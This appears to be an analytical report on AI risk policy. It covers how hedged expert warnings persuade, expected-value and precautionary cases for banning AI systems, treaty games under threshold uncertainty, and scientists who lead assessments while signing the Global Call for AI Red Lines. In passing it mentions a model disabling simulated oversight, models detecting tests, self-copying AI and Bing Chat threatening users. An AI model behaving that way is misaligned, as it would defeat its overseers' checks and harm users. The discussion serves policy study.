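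The added sentence about a crisis made no further difference to worry or policy support. Many participants had already guessed fairly accurately how many scientists see a crisis, so they had little to learn. Većkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88% agreement may not be high enough to persuade people, because even a small amount of dissent can weaken such messages. If so, AI campaigners would struggle to persuade people by citing expert agreement, since no particular ban has close to 88%.

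The message worked best on people who were least familiar with it, and it also worked on those who distrusted climate scientists or leaned to the right. These groups started with lower estimates, so they had more room to move. This is encouraging for campaigns about AI, a newer topic on which fewer people have heard what experts think. However, the samples were not representative, as about two thirds of participants had a university degree. Each participant also saw only one message, whereas a campaign repeats its message for years.

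Truthfully reporting a weak expert consensus might reduce people's concern, though falsely claiming a strong one would be dishonest. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes an experiment in which some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agreed and others that only 63% did. Participants' beliefs shifted with the consensus they perceived. A campaigner who advertises a bare majority may therefore be telling people who had assumed near-unanimity that experts are less worried than they thought.

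Support for a measure also depends on whether people think it will work. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports randomised trials in Norway and the United States in which participants read about evidence that wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. When the text reported how uncertain the evidence was, fewer of them intended to wear glasses. The researchers considered this reasonable, since people who are less sure of a benefit have less reason to act. The uncertainty was about the remedy rather than the disease, so for AI red lines, doubts about whether inspectors could enforce a ban may reduce support more than doubts about the danger.

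### The missing AI experiments

A limited search found no experiment that compared the same AI warning with and without a hedge, or that told some readers that AI experts agree and others that they disagree. Such experiments may exist, but the closest studies found test other questions.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* comes closest to measuring persuasion. After a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, and 96% of those who answered afterwards agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew least about the subject changed their minds most, as in the climate experiment. But the study had no comparison group and did not vary how much uncertainty the speakers expressed. The result shows that a whole evening can shift opinion much further than one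 sentence about climate scientists does, at least among people already interested.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks respondents to rate from 1 to 7 how predictable AI's consequences are for society. The ratings measure how uncertain people already feel, which is a useful baseline for testing hedged warnings, but they don't show how people react when an expert admits to being unsure.

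*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, partly to see which safety arguments changed their views. The experts fell into two camps, but 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A campaigner could report that agreement honestly by also saying that the sample was small and that the experts were endorsing concern, not a prohibition.

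Policymakers matter most for a treaty, and there is even less evidence about them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports a survey conducted in 2022 and 2023 and identifies only one earlier study of what American policymakers think about AI. Neither study was an experiment on messages. A diplomat may react to a hedge differently from a member of the public, because she has advisers who can explain it and a government that may be looking for a reason to delay. Haas's theory predicts that uncertainty would make her consult experts more, but none of the experiments above tests that.

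The same paper notes that polls already show most Americans favour regulating AI. If that is right, wording that persuades a few more people may not help much, although wanting a ban is a much stronger position than favouring regulation.

### One sentence in three versions

Bengio and colleagues write that "expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly". A campaigner could keep that hedge, remove it, or replace it with numbers from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey.

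| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Hedge kept | Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly. |
| Hedge removed | Experts warn that people could lose control of AI. |
| Hedge as a range | Surveyed AI researchers gave a median 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Half of the answers were between 1% and 25%. |

The experiments suggest that the version that keeps the hedge is the least persuasive. It reports disagreement, which had the worst record in Gustafson and Rice's review, and "varies greatly" is too vague to tell a reader whether the experts' estimates run from 1% to 5% or from zero to near certainty. The loss of persuasiveness would probably be small, since Guo and colleagues' average for disagreement was only 0.12, and readers would be unlikely to think worse of the report's writers.

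Without the hedge, the statement is still true, because some experts do issue that warning, and it is close to the Global Call's line that "many experts" warn of losing control. Most readers would probably assume more expert agreement than exists. If perceived agreement has the same effect for AI as for climate change, this might make them slightly more likely to believe in the danger but would hardly affect their support for a ban.

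Leaving out uncertainty might reduce trust later, when readers discover that experts disagree. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment by Batteux and colleagues in which people read about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. When they later learned that the vaccines worked less well than they had been told, those who had first read a confident message lost more trust in the government's representative than those who had read an uncertain one. The uncertain message had not necessarily reduced trust at the start. Results in AI change within months and prominent sceptics such as LeCun are easy to find, so a campaigner who leaves out uncertainty should expect the same problem.

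The experiments favour the version that hedges with a range. It gives a best estimate with a range, which was the safest numerical format in van der Bles and colleagues' third experiment. It also includes the low end as well as the high one, and contains the most information.

But the range has problems that the sea level forecast didn't have. It describes the spread of researchers' opinions, and nobody knows whether readers would treat it as a margin of error or as a sign that experts disagree. It covers only the middle half of the answers. Using it also changes the subject, because people could lose control of an AI system without going extinct, or use AI to cause extinction while still controlling it. A careful campaigner would also mention the low response rate and admit that nobody can check the estimates. That admission resembles the caveat about storm surges in Howe and colleagues'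 experiment, so it might undo the benefit of giving a range.

Even at the low end of the sea level forecast, the water rises by a foot, but the low end of the AI range leaves a 99% chance that the catastrophe never happens. A sceptical reader may consider only that low estimate.

The direction of these predictions is more reliable than their size. Guo and colleagues found that uncertainty slightly reduced credibility in studies about health but not in studies about technology or the environment, which suggests that hedging may hurt the credibility of AI warnings less than the COVID-19 results imply. But that finding may not apply to warnings about extinction, because the technologies studied included nanotechnology and gene editing, and experts on those subjects were not telling the public that their work might kill everyone.

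Researchers could test the three versions fairly cheaply. They would randomly assign one version to each participant, ask about belief in the danger and support for a specific ban, then show participants a quotation from a prominent sceptic a few weeks later to see whose trust falls. They could also put the same questions to officials who work on AI policy, though recruiting enough of them would be much harder.

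## Can uncertain findings justify a prohibition, and can states agree on one?

Uncertain findings can justify a prohibition if the possible harm is large enough and the ban would work without being too burdensome. States may still fail to agree on a ban. In experiments that imitate treaty talks, players cooperate well when they don't know how bad a catastrophe would be, but badly when they don't know what would trigger it.

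### From "cannot rule out" to "prohibit"

A campaigner who starts from the finding that tests could not rule out AI help with biological weapons needs roughly five premises to reach a ban:

1. Experts cannot rule out that AI systems of a certain kind would cause a catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe would be so bad that people should pay a good deal to avoid even a small chance of it.
3. A prohibition would remove a substantial share of the risk.
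4. No milder measure would do nearly as well at a lower cost.
5. The ban would cost less, including any new dangers it created, than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

Expert assessments mostly support the claim that catastrophe is possible, and they give some indication of how bad it would be. But "cannot rule out" is a very weak claim. Nobody can rule out that a new messaging app will start a war, for example, yet this doesn't lead people to propose banning messaging apps. Campaigners need at least a plausible account of how the harm would happen, and preferably some idea of how likely it is.

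### How likely is likely enough?

The usual way to combine these premises is to compare the cost of a ban with the loss it would prevent on average. Let *p* be the probability of the harm without a ban, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of the risk that the ban removes, and *C* the cost of the ban. The ban prevents an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth having when

*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

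Suppose a ban would cause a loss of 1, a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, and the ban would halve the risk of catastrophe. The ban is then worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe without it is above 0.2%. An expert who puts that probability at 0.1% should oppose the ban, because it would prevent an expected loss of only 0.5, while one who puts it at 10% should support the ban, because it would prevent an expected loss of 50. The two could agree about everything except the probability and still recommend opposite policies. Surveyed AI researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction differ by at least this much.

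A minister can act without knowing which expert is right. If she gives the worried expert a 2% chance of being right and the calm expert a 98% chance, her own estimate should be about 0.3%, which is enough to justify the ban. In this calculation, disagreement among experts helps the campaigner, because the worried expert's estimate raises the average much more than the calm expert's lowers it.

The conclusion is sensitive to the other numbers, though, as a few variations show.

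| Situation | Cost | Share of risk removed | The ban pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 50% | 0.2% |
| Developers can easily evade the ban | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| The ban also stops a lot of useful AI | 20 | 50% | 4% |
| Safeguards that cost 0.1 would already remove 40% | 0.9 extra | 10% extra | 0.9% |

The last row matters most in practice, because governments rarely choose between a ban and nothing. If safeguards already remove most of the risk that a ban would remove, only the small remaining reduction can justify the ban's extra drawbacks. A ban could also increase the risk, for example by moving development to a less careful country. *r* would then be negative, and no probability of catastrophe would be high enough to justify the ban.

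The formula is also easy to abuse. Anyone can make the probability needed to justify a ban as small as they like by imagining a larger loss, so a campaigner who relies only on the size of the catastrophe could justify prohibiting almost anything. The best protection is to demand evidence that the ban would work, the part of the argument that the AI assessments cover least. Campaigners might therefore gain more from good research on inspection and enforcement than from another estimate of the probability of extinction.

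### Precaution without probabilities

Some philosophers think that policymakers can justify precautions without estimating a probability. In 2006 Stephen Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, argued that it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case when four conditions hold:

- the decision maker has no reliable probabilities, or good reason to discount the ones she has;
- she cares little about what she could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
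- the other options could lead to outcomes she can't accept;
- the outcomes she is considering are realistic, and not merely imaginable.

Loss of control over AI arguably meets Gardiner's conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. Whether the condition about gains holds depends on what the ban covers. It fails for a ban on advanced AI in general, because people care a great deal about new medicines and economic growth. It is doubtful for a ban on superintelligence, because supporters of superintelligence expect enormous benefits. It is more plausible for a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission, because hardly anyone needs them. The conditions therefore support narrow red lines much better than broad ones.

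One objection is that calling an outcome "realistic" still involves judging its probability, since a realistic outcome is presumably one that isn't too unlikely. Gardiner's defenders can reply that people often judge whether a scenario is realistic by asking how it would come about, without putting a number on it. If a model disables simulated oversight in a laboratory, one step of a scenario becomes more realistic, even if nobody can say how probable the whole scenario is. That reply seems right, but it doesn't settle the matter for AI, because sceptics such as LeCun dispute whether takeover scenarios are realistic.

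Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects more generally that the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every option. If governments must avoid any action that might lead to serious harm, they can't permit a risky technology, but they can't ban it either, because the ban might also lead to serious harm. For example, a ban on AI with advanced hacking skills might leave hospitals without the tools to find flaws in their own software. People who think the principle gives clear advice are usually looking at only one of the risks.

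The objection defeats the simplest version of the precautionary argument but is weaker against Gardiner's, which is based on comparing worst cases. If a ban would at worst delay some useful products by ten years, while permission could at worst lead to human extinction, a ban is fairly clearly the cautious choice. A government can also lift a ban that turns out to be a mistake. Sunstein himself has defended a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate. The comparison is harder when both options could end in disaster. Someone who believes a ban would hand the most powerful AI to a hostile government won't accept that it is the cautious choice.

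Narayanan and Kapoor challenge the probability estimates themselves in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that it may be too late to act by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk. But they point out that governments have to set priorities, and give little attention to risks such as an alien invasion. Forecasters can estimate a probability well if they have many similar past cases or a reliable theory of the process, as astronomers do for an asteroid. They have neither for extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think putting a percentage on a guess makes speculation look like measurement, and they recommend policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

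Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that nobody should base a treaty on the difference between a 5% and a 10% estimate. But a government that refuses to estimate the probability still has to decide whether to ban anything. If it allows a system that it could have banned while sacrificing little, it acts as though the probability were too low to justify a ban, even if it never says so. And if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. A narrow red line may also pass Narayanan and Kapoor's own test. Forbidding AI control of nuclear launches would give up very little, and it would make sense even to someone who thinks that AI will never threaten humanity's existence.

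### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued that governments should adopt "highly committal policy" on AI only when the evidence for the risks it addresses meets a high standard. An international prohibition would be among the most committal policies. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that demanding evidence can stop governments from obtaining it. They also quoted politicians who had used similar language, including Governor Newsom, who wrote when he vetoed California's SB 1047 that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

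Casper and colleagues think the existing evidence is biased in several ways. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are easier to measure than others, and researchers can't collect evidence of an accident that has never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and engineers who looked only at that record would have thought it safe. Industry also employs or funds many of the researchers. Five members of Bommasani's group had ties to companies that regulation might affect, and their article did not disclose those ties.

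The paper compares calls for more evidence on AI with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which exaggerated scientific doubt to delay regulation. The comparison works well for information that companies already have and don't publish, but less well for AI systems that nobody has built, because the tobacco companies were disputing evidence about deaths that had already occurred.

The paper by Casper and colleagues mostly doesn't support the campaign for red lines. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits *what* developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits *how* they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They write that limited scientific understanding "can be a legitimate (but not necessarily decisive) argument" for postponing substantive regulation. But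 they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information.

A red line is a substantive rule, so the paper doesn't argue that governments should prohibit AI systems while the evidence is thin, but it doesn't rule that out. Its 15 recommendations include registering the most advanced systems, having outsiders assess their risks, and reporting serious incidents. By its count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them, and the United States and the United Kingdom had adopted one each.

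Bommasani's group came closer to this position in July 2025, when all seventeen members and three others published a revised case for evidence-based policy. They acknowledged that industries had used such language to justify inaction. This time, they also listed their company positions. They asked governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to publish more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect independent researchers from legal threats. The two groups now seem to disagree more about rhetoric than about what a government should do first.

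Bommasani and his co-authors also mention that in fiscal and disaster policy, governments often agree in advance how they will respond if a certain kind of evidence appears. This approach could be useful to campaigners because people who disagree about whether the evidence will appear can still agree on the response. Two governments whose advisers put the danger of self-copying AI at 0.1% and 10% could sign a treaty now that would prohibit such systems once a specified test showed that one could escape its developer's control. The test is the weak point, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Such a treaty also wouldn't be a red line in the Global Call's sense until the condition was met, and for some dangers that might be too late.

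### Uncertain losses and uncertain thresholds

Even if every government accepted the case for a ban, each might prefer to leave the sacrifices to the others. Economists have studied this problem in climate treaties, where countries share the benefit of lower emissions but each pays for its own cuts.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how uncertainty affects such a treaty with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group and another €20 that they couldn't spend but could lose. Ten of each student's chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each player in the group €0.05, but if the group contributed too few, everyone lost money in a catastrophe. Before deciding what to contribute, the students proposed a target for the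 group and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding.

The game had four versions, each played by ten groups. In the uncertain versions, a spinning wheel determined the loss or the threshold after the students had contributed.

| Chips needed | Loss for each player | Average target proposed | Average contribution | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
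| 150 | €10 to €20 | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. When the students knew the threshold, 98% of them contributed at least as much as they had pledged, and each of the two failures was caused by a single player who broke a pledge. Uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation. Groups that didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets but contributed only about half as much, and at least three quarters of their members gave less than they had promised. Sixteen of these twenty groups contributed so little that catastrophe was certain, and the other four faced at least an 80% chance of it.

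*Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) reached a similar result in theory. Uncertainty about the threshold for a catastrophe typically makes coordination collapse, while uncertainty about its impact doesn't change whether a treaty can prevent it. Barrett also found that it makes little difference whether extreme thresholds are very rare or only fairly rare.

### Why each state holds back

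A simplified example helps explain why. Suppose ten states would each lose 20 in a catastrophe, and a state loses 1 for each unit of restraint it supplies. A unit might be a month's delay in developing a dangerous kind of AI system.

If everyone knows that 150 units will prevent the catastrophe, each state can supply 15. A state that drops out saves 15 but loses 20, and a state that supplies only 14 saves 1 and still loses 20. No state gains by cheating as long as the others keep their word, so the agreement is stable. Doing nothing is also stable, because no state would supply all 150 units alone to avoid a loss of 20. The states therefore need to talk to agree on 15 each.

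Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each additional unit lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. This reduces the expected loss of the state that supplies it by 0.01 × 20, or 0.2, and the combined expected loss of all ten states by 2. The group gains twice what the unit costs, but the state that supplies it gains only a fifth of that cost. Each state therefore holds back, and the agreement fails.

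If each state stands to lose 20, the group just breaks even when it supplies all 200 units, because the first 100 units cost 100 and don't reduce the risk. The problem would remain even if the group came out ahead. With a loss of 30 per state, the group would gain 100 by supplying all 200 units, but a state would still get back only 0.3 for each unit it supplied.

Each state's loss would have to exceed 100 before restraint within this range was in its own interest. This matters for AI because some campaigners think the loss would be extinction. A government that agreed, and thought the probability reasonably high, would have a selfish reason to restrain its own developers whatever other states did. The experiment is a better guide to governments that consider the danger serious but unlikely, which is probably most of them.

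Better science could also make the agreement work, but only if it located the threshold very precisely. If the threshold lies within a range *w* units wide, one more unit saves its supplier 20/*w* on average, which exceeds the cost of 1 only when *w* is below 20. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg described a dividing line of this kind and found that players were very sensitive to it. In their follow-up, which again used the €15 loss, no group avoided catastrophe when the threshold lay between 140 and 160 chips, but four in ten did when it lay between 145 and 155.

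Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested a more realistic game in which groups of six played ten rounds and could see what the others had contributed. The average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90% with a known threshold of $120 and 42% with a threshold anywhere from $0 to $240, a smaller drop than in the single-round game. In other groups, the researchers narrowed the range without warning halfway through. Narrowing it to $84–156 didn't help. Narrowing it to $108–132 raised the chance to 61%, but the improvement was not statistically significant, with only ten groups in each version.

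Even then, most groups stopped near $120, which left a large risk. Another $2 from each player would have raised the total to $132 and eliminated the risk, but only two groups in ten reached that amount. This should discourage campaigners who expect governments to take extra care when scientists can't locate a danger exactly.

These were games for small sums, mostly with students, and every player was in the same position. States competing over AI are less equal, and one that breaks an agreement might gain a military or economic lead as well as save money. But the experiments suggest that some kinds of expert uncertainty are worse for a treaty than others. Governments can still cooperate if the Safety Report says that experts can't tell how many people an AI-assisted pandemic would kill. But if it says that nobody knows what level of capability would make loss of control likely, each government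 can hope that its own next model is below that level.

### Can governments agree on a threshold that science hasn't found?

A red line could in principle replace an unknown danger point with an agreed one. Diplomats would pick a level of AI capability, and every state would know what it had promised. Climate negotiators did something similar with their 2°C limit. Hurlstone and colleagues note that governments described it in 2009 as "the scientific view", although there was no scientific view that danger begins at 2°C. Barrett and Dannenberg suspect that negotiators wanted the threshold to come from science because a political one would not have been credible.

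Suppose the ten states in the example sign a treaty for 150 units while the true threshold still lies somewhere between 100 and 200. A state that supplies 14 units instead of 15 still saves 1 and adds only 0.2 to its own expected loss. The treaty makes this cheating easier to recognise but not unprofitable. To deter it, the other states would have to impose a penalty of more than 0.8 for each missing unit. Fear of the catastrophe would be enough if scientists had found the threshold, but the signatories have to enforce a figure that diplomats have chosen.

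This is less of a problem if crossing the line is a single, obvious act. A state that agreed to delay its AI developers by 15 months can quietly delay them by only 14, but if it promised not to give AI any control over nuclear launches, giving it even partial control would clearly break the promise. Red lines on uses may therefore hold better than red lines on capabilities, which tend to improve gradually, provided that other states can detect violations.

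Researchers who work on AI thresholds mostly accept that they can't wait for science to establish one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes three kinds of limit. A compute threshold limits the computing power used in training, a capability threshold limits what a model can do, and a risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. Older industries use risk thresholds. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider the risk from a plant unacceptable if a member of the public's annual chance of being killed by it is above one in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below one in a million.

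Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are the best kind in principle, but that AI risk estimates are too unreliable to base decisions on alone. They want companies to use a risk threshold to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, because that means weighing benefits to some people against danger to others. They also warn that a strict numerical limit would encourage companies to produce low estimates.

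Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, are more willing to act on poor data. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, so that developers stop short of the point where harm seems likely. Engineers do this when they build a bridge to carry more than its expected load. In the example of the ten states, a margin would mean aiming for all 200 units. This is sensible advice for a single regulator who can enforce it, but in an agreement between states, the margin is the part each government will be most tempted to skip, like the players who wouldn't pay an extra $2.

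At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they intended to define thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Raman and colleagues, publishing that February, still found no common definition or scale for intolerable risk and declined to draw red lines themselves. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reported that thresholds were still largely qualitative. A phrase such as "meaningful uplift" for someone making a biological weapon identifies the right danger, but two inspectors could apply it to the same model and reach different conclusions.

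The workshop's participants also pointed out that it will become harder to measure how much AI helps attackers. Researchers need to know what attackers can do without AI, and cases without it will be harder to find as it becomes a routine part of hacking. If governments postpone a threshold until the measurements improve, some of those measurements may become impossible.

### What the Montreal Protocol shows

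The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging precedent, because governments signed it before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole. Two chemists in California had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985. It was much larger than any model had predicted, and some researchers blamed unusual winds or solar activity instead of CFCs. Aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements over Antarctica when governments signed the treaty in September 1987.

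The negotiators did have good evidence that CFCs threatened the ozone layer in general. The original treaty froze consumption of the main CFCs and then required developed countries to halve it by the end of the century, but it didn't ban them. Governments agreed to a complete phase-out only in 1990, after scientists had confirmed the cause of the hole, and they still allowed exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. The precedent therefore supports a binding international limit under uncertainty, but it gives weaker support for a prohibition and none for a rule without exceptions.

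The treaty also succeeded without a known threshold. Its 50% cut was a diplomatic compromise, and nobody had found that the ozone layer would survive that cut but collapse after one of 49%. The experiments suggest that many countries would have left the cuts to others if fear of the damage had been their only reason to act. But the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that if a country would lose more from such restrictions than it gained from free riding, it would want to join as long as it expected the others to. They also give the example of an agreement on technical standards for oil tankers, which reduced spills because each country gained more from the standard as others adopted it.

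AI campaigners could look for a similar penalty. Developers of the most advanced systems need specialised chips that only a few countries can make, so those countries could refuse to sell chips to states that stayed outside an agreement. That might persuade a middle-sized country to join. It would work less well on the United States or China, each of which has a large AI industry and might expect to gain more from leading the field than it would lose in trade. CFCs were also much easier to regulate than AI would be. Inspectors could identify the chemicals, governments could measure the quantities, and companies were already developing substitutes.

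A campaigner who followed the Montreal example closely would first ask for a modest binding limit, with a penalty for states that stayed out and a fixed date for scientists to report back, and expect a ban later. The Global Call's signatories want the prohibition at the start. They have one good reason not to copy Montreal exactly. Governments took nearly three years to move from agreeing to halve CFCs to agreeing to phase them out, and AI systems could change a great deal in that time.

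## Can scientists assess the evidence and also call for a ban?

Scientists can probably campaign for a policy without losing much public trust, judging by the few experiments on the question. Leading an official assessment while campaigning is riskier, because the leader helps decide what the assessment covers and opponents can use the campaigning to dismiss its findings. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and he has also signed the Global Call.

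### Who does both?

| Person or organisation | Role in an expert assessment | Role in the Global Call |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair of the Safety Report, co-chair of the UN panel | Signatory |
| Maria Ressa | Co-chair of the UN panel | Signatory, announced the call at the UN |
| Sören Mindermann | Former scientific lead of the Safety Report | Signatory |
| Daron Acemoglu, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report | Signatories |
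| The Future Society | Reviewer of the 2026 Safety Report | Joint manager of the campaign |
| Jean Jouzel, Riccardo Valentini | Former IPCC posts | Signatories |

The five senior advisers are a minority of the 24 who advised on the report. On the main page of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the only signatories from the 40-member UN panel are its co-chairs. The same problem doesn't arise for Jouzel and Valentini, because the IPCC doesn't assess AI.

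The campaign's organisers list Bengio as chair of the Safety Report and Mindermann as its scientific lead. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the report supports the call, although it carries a disclaimer that it endorses no policy. The report's own list of contributors gives Bengio's university, his research institute and LawZero, a non-profit he helps to run, but doesn't mention that he signed the call.

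Ressa announced the Global Call in September 2025, months before she joined the panel. According to the UN's FAQ about the panel, its members elected her and Bengio on 3 March 2026. Both signatures had then been public for more than five months. Either the members didn't think signing disqualified Ressa and Bengio, or they hadn't checked whether the two had signed.

### How the co-chairs defend it

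At the launch of the panel's report in July 2026, Bengio said that if the panel made recommendations, its work would become "very politicized" and its ability to provide evidence would suffer. According to the UN transcript, he distinguished truth from preferences (people's values and wishes) and said that mixing the two distorts the truth. He gave the example of the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. He also said that many scientists, including himself and Ressa, take part in policy debates outside the UN.

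Bengio therefore separates science from policy in the panel's documents but doesn't expect its members to stay out of policy debates elsewhere. This position is coherent, since we accept rulings from judges who have political opinions. But we usually expect judges not to campaign on questions that may come before them. The same concern could apply to the UN panel, because the Global Call's organisers want it to write a brief on red lines.

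Both co-chairs try to tell listeners which role they are speaking in. When the Safety Report came out in February 2026, Transformer's article *Yoshua Bengio* quoted Bengio as saying that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest, and noted that he was speaking as a researcher and not as the report's chair. At the UN launch, Ressa stepped out of her role as panel chair before saying that citizens would have to act if governments didn't.

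Audiences may not keep track of whether scientists are assessing evidence or calling for action. The National, a newspaper based in Abu Dhabi, wrote that the panel's July report "urged governments" to strengthen international cooperation and invest in expertise. The panel isn't supposed to urge anything, though some passages in its report do sound like advice. Readers who learn that both chairs have signed a campaign will probably be even more likely to mistake the panel's assessment for an appeal.

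### Honest brokers

Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, made the best-known argument for separating assessment from advocacy in his book *The Honest Broker* (2007). He distinguishes an issue advocate, who uses science to argue for one option, from an honest broker, who sets out several options and what each would probably achieve, and leaves the choice to others. Pielke considers both roles legitimate in a democracy. He objects to what he calls stealth advocacy, in which scientists claim to present only the facts while steering their audience towards a policy.

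By this standard, it was better for Bengio to sign than to keep his conviction to himself, because readers can take his view into account. Pielke's argument challenges the assessments more than their chairs. An honest broker on AI would compare a prohibition with licensing, outside testing and company thresholds, and estimate how much of the risk each would remove. The rule against prescribing policy allows such a comparison, but neither assessment makes it for red lines.

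Pielke also thought that committees usually make better honest brokers than individuals, because their members want different things. His argument is more reassuring about the UN panel than about the Safety Report. Bengio is one of forty members of the UN panel and co-chairs it. He also chairs the Safety Report, and the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give the chair the final decision on its scope, writers and wording. Members of the expert advisory panel who still disagree with a near-final draft can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix, but they can't outvote him.

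The chair doesn't seem to have slanted the 2026 Safety Report towards his campaign. Its contributors include prominent sceptics. It also keeps the reassurance about current systems that the UN panel left out and other researchers' doubts about red lines, both of which a campaigner editing for effect would have cut.

It is harder to check how the team chose its topics. Its decision to focus on emerging risks gave a larger share of the report to the dangers that most worry Bengio. The team had sensible reasons, and a chair with no interest in red lines might have made the same decision. But nobody outside the team can tell whether that is so, which is a drawback of having a campaigner in charge, even an honest one.

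### The case for speaking out

The chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and they called for a ban that same year. Rowland later asked what use it was to be able to make predictions if scientists would only stand around and wait for them to come true. Manufacturers attacked the two men for years, but they turned out to be right and shared a Nobel Prize in 1995.

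However, a separate committee of the US National Academy of Sciences did the official assessment, and its 1976 report broadly supported the theory. Politicians who distrusted Rowland could read the committee's work instead. The ozone case is therefore a strong precedent for scientists who campaign, but it gives little support for letting campaigners chair the assessment.

In a 2009 article about environmental scientists, the philosopher Michael Nelson and the ecologist John Vucetich argued that scientists are citizens first, and that citizens have a duty to promote what they have good reason to believe is right, as long as they do so openly and honestly. Citizens don't have to be experts on treaties to ask for one, so AI researchers can ask for one even if their expertise is in how neural networks learn. It becomes a problem if their scientific titles lead people to think the demand is itself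 a scientific finding.

At the UN launch, an AFP reporter argued that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate change without success, and that many of its experts had since become advocates and told governments what to do. Bengio agreed that scientists' voices matter in policy debates, but pointed out that the UN had created a separate body, the Global Dialogue, for governments to discuss policy. Ressa later added that careful, hedged warnings are "quiet by nature" and lose to louder voices. If she is right, scientists who only write assessments leave the public debate to people who know less.

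Keeping campaigners out of assessments would also introduce a bias. An assessment that excluded everyone who had signed the Global Call would lose Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Yao, and the remaining experts would probably be less worried about AI. Researchers employed by AI companies would also make up a larger share of them. This is a good reason to let signatories write and advise on assessments, but it doesn't show that one of them has to be in charge.

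### What audiences think of scientists who campaign

*Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (Kotcher, Myers and colleagues, 2017) reports the standard experiment. The researchers showed each of 1,235 Americans a biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts by him. The mildest post reported a finding about carbon dioxide. Others described risks, discussed policy or urged action in general, and the two strongest asked for a specific measure.

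The scientist was about equally credible in five of the six versions, including one where he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists in general didn't differ significantly between the versions.

The climate scientist asked for a specific policy in two of the posts, but only the call for nuclear power hurt him, so the content of the demand mattered. Participants may have thought nuclear power was an odd thing for a climate scientist to want, or they may simply have disliked it. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

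A follow-up by Beall, Myers and colleagues, also published in 2017, tested how 2,453 Americans responded to a scientist's statements on climate change, severe weather, flu and marijuana. Recommending a solution sometimes raised the scientist's credibility and in one case lowered it, depending on the topic and the proposal. Participants' views of his motives explained part of the difference, particularly whether they thought he wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

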